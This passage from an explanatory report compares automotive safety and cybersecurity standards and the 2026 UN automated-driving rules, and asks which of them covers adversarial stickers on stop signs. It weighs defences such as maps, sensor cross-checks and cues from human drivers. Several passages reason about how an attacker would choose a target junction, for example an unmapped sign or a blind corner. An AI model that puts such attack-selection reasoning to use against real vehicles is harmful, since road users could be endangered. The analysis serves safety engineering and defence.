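The oldest of these, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes the standard as covering random hardware faults and systematic software failures. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers using the standard rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, by exposure (how often a car is in such a situation) and by controllability (whether someone could still prevent the harm). These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

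ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is for systems that work as designed but not well enough. It calls the causes "functional insufficiencies". The NHTSA letter, as quoted by Carrier Management (2026), uses the same term for cars that fail to respond properly to flares and flashing lights. Attacks come under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI.

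| Why the car misses a stop sign | Main standard |
|---|---|
| The camera's cable works loose | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun washes out the image | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the neural network |
| An intruder changes the detection software | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Someone puts stickers on the sign | Split between safety and cybersecurity |

The last row is hard to classify because the error has two causes: the detector has a weakness, and a person exploits it. The weakness would be a functional insufficiency if dirt or graffiti exposed it, but deliberate exploitation makes it an attack. ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats", and ISO's abstract for what appears to be the next edition keeps the exclusion. The same marks on the same sign could therefore fall under different standards depending on whether the person who made them intended to deceive cars.

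*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 treats insufficiencies separately from faults because they need different remedies. A spare camera helps if the first one breaks, but not if both feed a detector that can't recognise the sign. Keeping the standards separate means extra work to make the two sets of safety documents consistent. For driverless cars, ISO 21448 also suggests translating an acceptable risk for the whole car into a required performance for each component, but it doesn't explain clearly how to do this. A company could therefore set a sensible limit on crashes without knowing how many missed signs that limit allows.

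In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) propose analysing hazards and attacks together. Their method starts with one description of the perception software, then lists the ways it could fail and the ways someone could make it fail. Safety engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability, while security engineers rate the impact of an attack and how feasible it is.

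In their example, a sticker on a vehicle makes the road appear empty to the software. They rate the impact and overall risk as high, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rate inserting an object that makes no sense in the scene as less feasible, because the car can detect it "if monitored". As in the argument about believable errors, an empty lane is harder to reject than a pedestrian floating in mid-air because it is an ordinary sight.

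These ratings are judgements. The sticker's rating depends mainly on access, so it is weak evidence of whether the sticker would work on a particular production car, which the tests by Wang and colleagues suggest is the harder part. Rating feasibility is still better than relying on exposure alone. In the invented example, exposure to cross traffic was 1 in 100 in ordinary driving and 1 in 5 at the junction the attacker picked, so a safety analysis based on normal traffic would have underestimated exposure by a factor of 20, even without considering the sign.

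Many countries also apply a binding rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which requires a carmaker to show that it manages cyber risks before an authority approves a new type of car. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its list of attacks includes fake messages from other vehicles and a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor, but no altered signs or objects. An entry on interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" could arguably cover a laser aimed at a lidar.

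A carmaker must also assess "any other relevant risk", which seems broad enough to include stickers on signs. But the authority has to decide whether an unlisted risk is relevant, whereas ignoring a listed one is an explicit ground for refusing approval. The listed remedy for tampering with sensors is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't help against stickers because the person placing them never touches the car. The cone on the bonnet is an even stranger case, because the person does touch the car but not its electronics.

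### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of governments adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves without a human watching the road. The rules don't cover driver assistance. Governments voted on the same requirements twice, once under each of two treaties, and passed them both times, according to CTV News. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement.

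The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. Under the 1998 treaty, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law. The law firm Sidley, which analysed the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA says the US has begun work on its own performance standards.

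The draft that Sidley analysed requires a car to "detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for driving. It makes no exception for objects that someone has tampered with, but it sets no numerical limits. Instead, the manufacturer has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A good safety case should cover how the car copes with altered signs, and an assessor could ask about this, though it isn't certain that they will.

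The rules also require a safe fallback, according to the security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, but a fallback doesn't help if the car detects nothing wrong. The rules rely largely on Regulation 155 to cover attacks, so they may be equally unclear about signs. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. Stickers on a sign don't clearly count as such a threat, though a crash they caused should still be reportable as a safety problem.

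The requirement to store driving data may be more useful. Investigators need to know what the car detected to tell whether a sign was hidden from it or its planner made a mistake, and the Ford crashes showed how little data some cars keep. The stored data would therefore need to include the camera images or the detector's output, as well as speed and braking.

### Ways to notice a believable error

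An error that the detector can't distinguish from a correct detection may still conflict with the car's other data. Comparing the two can reveal the error only if the other data isn't wrong in the same way.

A detailed map is the strongest check against hidden stop signs, but it may not include every sign. Suppose the fleet in the invented example has a map showing 95% of all stop signs, and its cars always obey the map. Accidental dangerous situations fall from one in a million approaches to one in 20 million. But an attacker who finds a busy junction with an unmapped sign, perhaps at roadworks, still makes one in 50 approaches there dangerous. The map makes driving much safer and the attacker's job harder, but an approach to the attacked sign is now 400,000 times as likely to become dangerous as an ordinary approach, up from 20,000 times without the map.

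If a car always follows the stricter of its map and its camera, invented signs also become more effective, because the car stops for any poster detected as a stop sign. A company could make this worse by automatically adding newly detected signs to its map, since a fake sign might keep affecting cars after someone has taken down the poster. Requiring a person to confirm such changes would prevent most of this, but the map would update more slowly.

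Disagreement between sensors can be a sign of an attack, and UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources as a defence against manipulated data. But nearly all disagreements have other causes. Suppose one approach in a million involves an attack, and a check flags 99% of attacks but also one in 10,000 ordinary approaches. If the car stopped in its lane at every flag, it would make about 100 needless stops for each attack it caught. A similar trade-off led Uber and Ford to restrict braking.

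The car could respond more mildly, for example by slowing down as if there might be a sign and saving the recording for the company to review. At a junction, slowing down delays the car by a few seconds and leaves it more room to brake for cross traffic. It is less suitable on a freeway, where slowing down for no visible reason is also risky.

Cars could also warn each other by radio. UNECE lists two ways to abuse such messages, by impersonating a real vehicle or by pretending to be many vehicles at once, and requires cars to verify that messages are authentic. Verification stops impostors, but an authentic message can still be wrong. If ten cars run the same detector and the same stickers fool them all, their agreement is almost no better evidence than one car's report. Messages from another manufacturer's cars would be stronger evidence.

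The behaviour of human drivers may be better evidence. People can usually still read the altered sign, so if the last three drivers all stopped at an empty-looking junction, they were probably responding to something there. This evidence is ambiguous, since people stop for many reasons, and it is unavailable when the road is empty. But the car needs no radio to collect it, and a pattern designed to fool a neural network is unlikely to change how people drive.

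Even if all of these checks fail, the car may still detect the crossing truck, because the attacker has altered only the sign. A car programmed to brake for crossing traffic regardless of right of way can narrowly avoid a collision after missing a stop sign. But it needs a clear view along the crossing road, and an attacker who can choose the junction can pick one with a blind corner.
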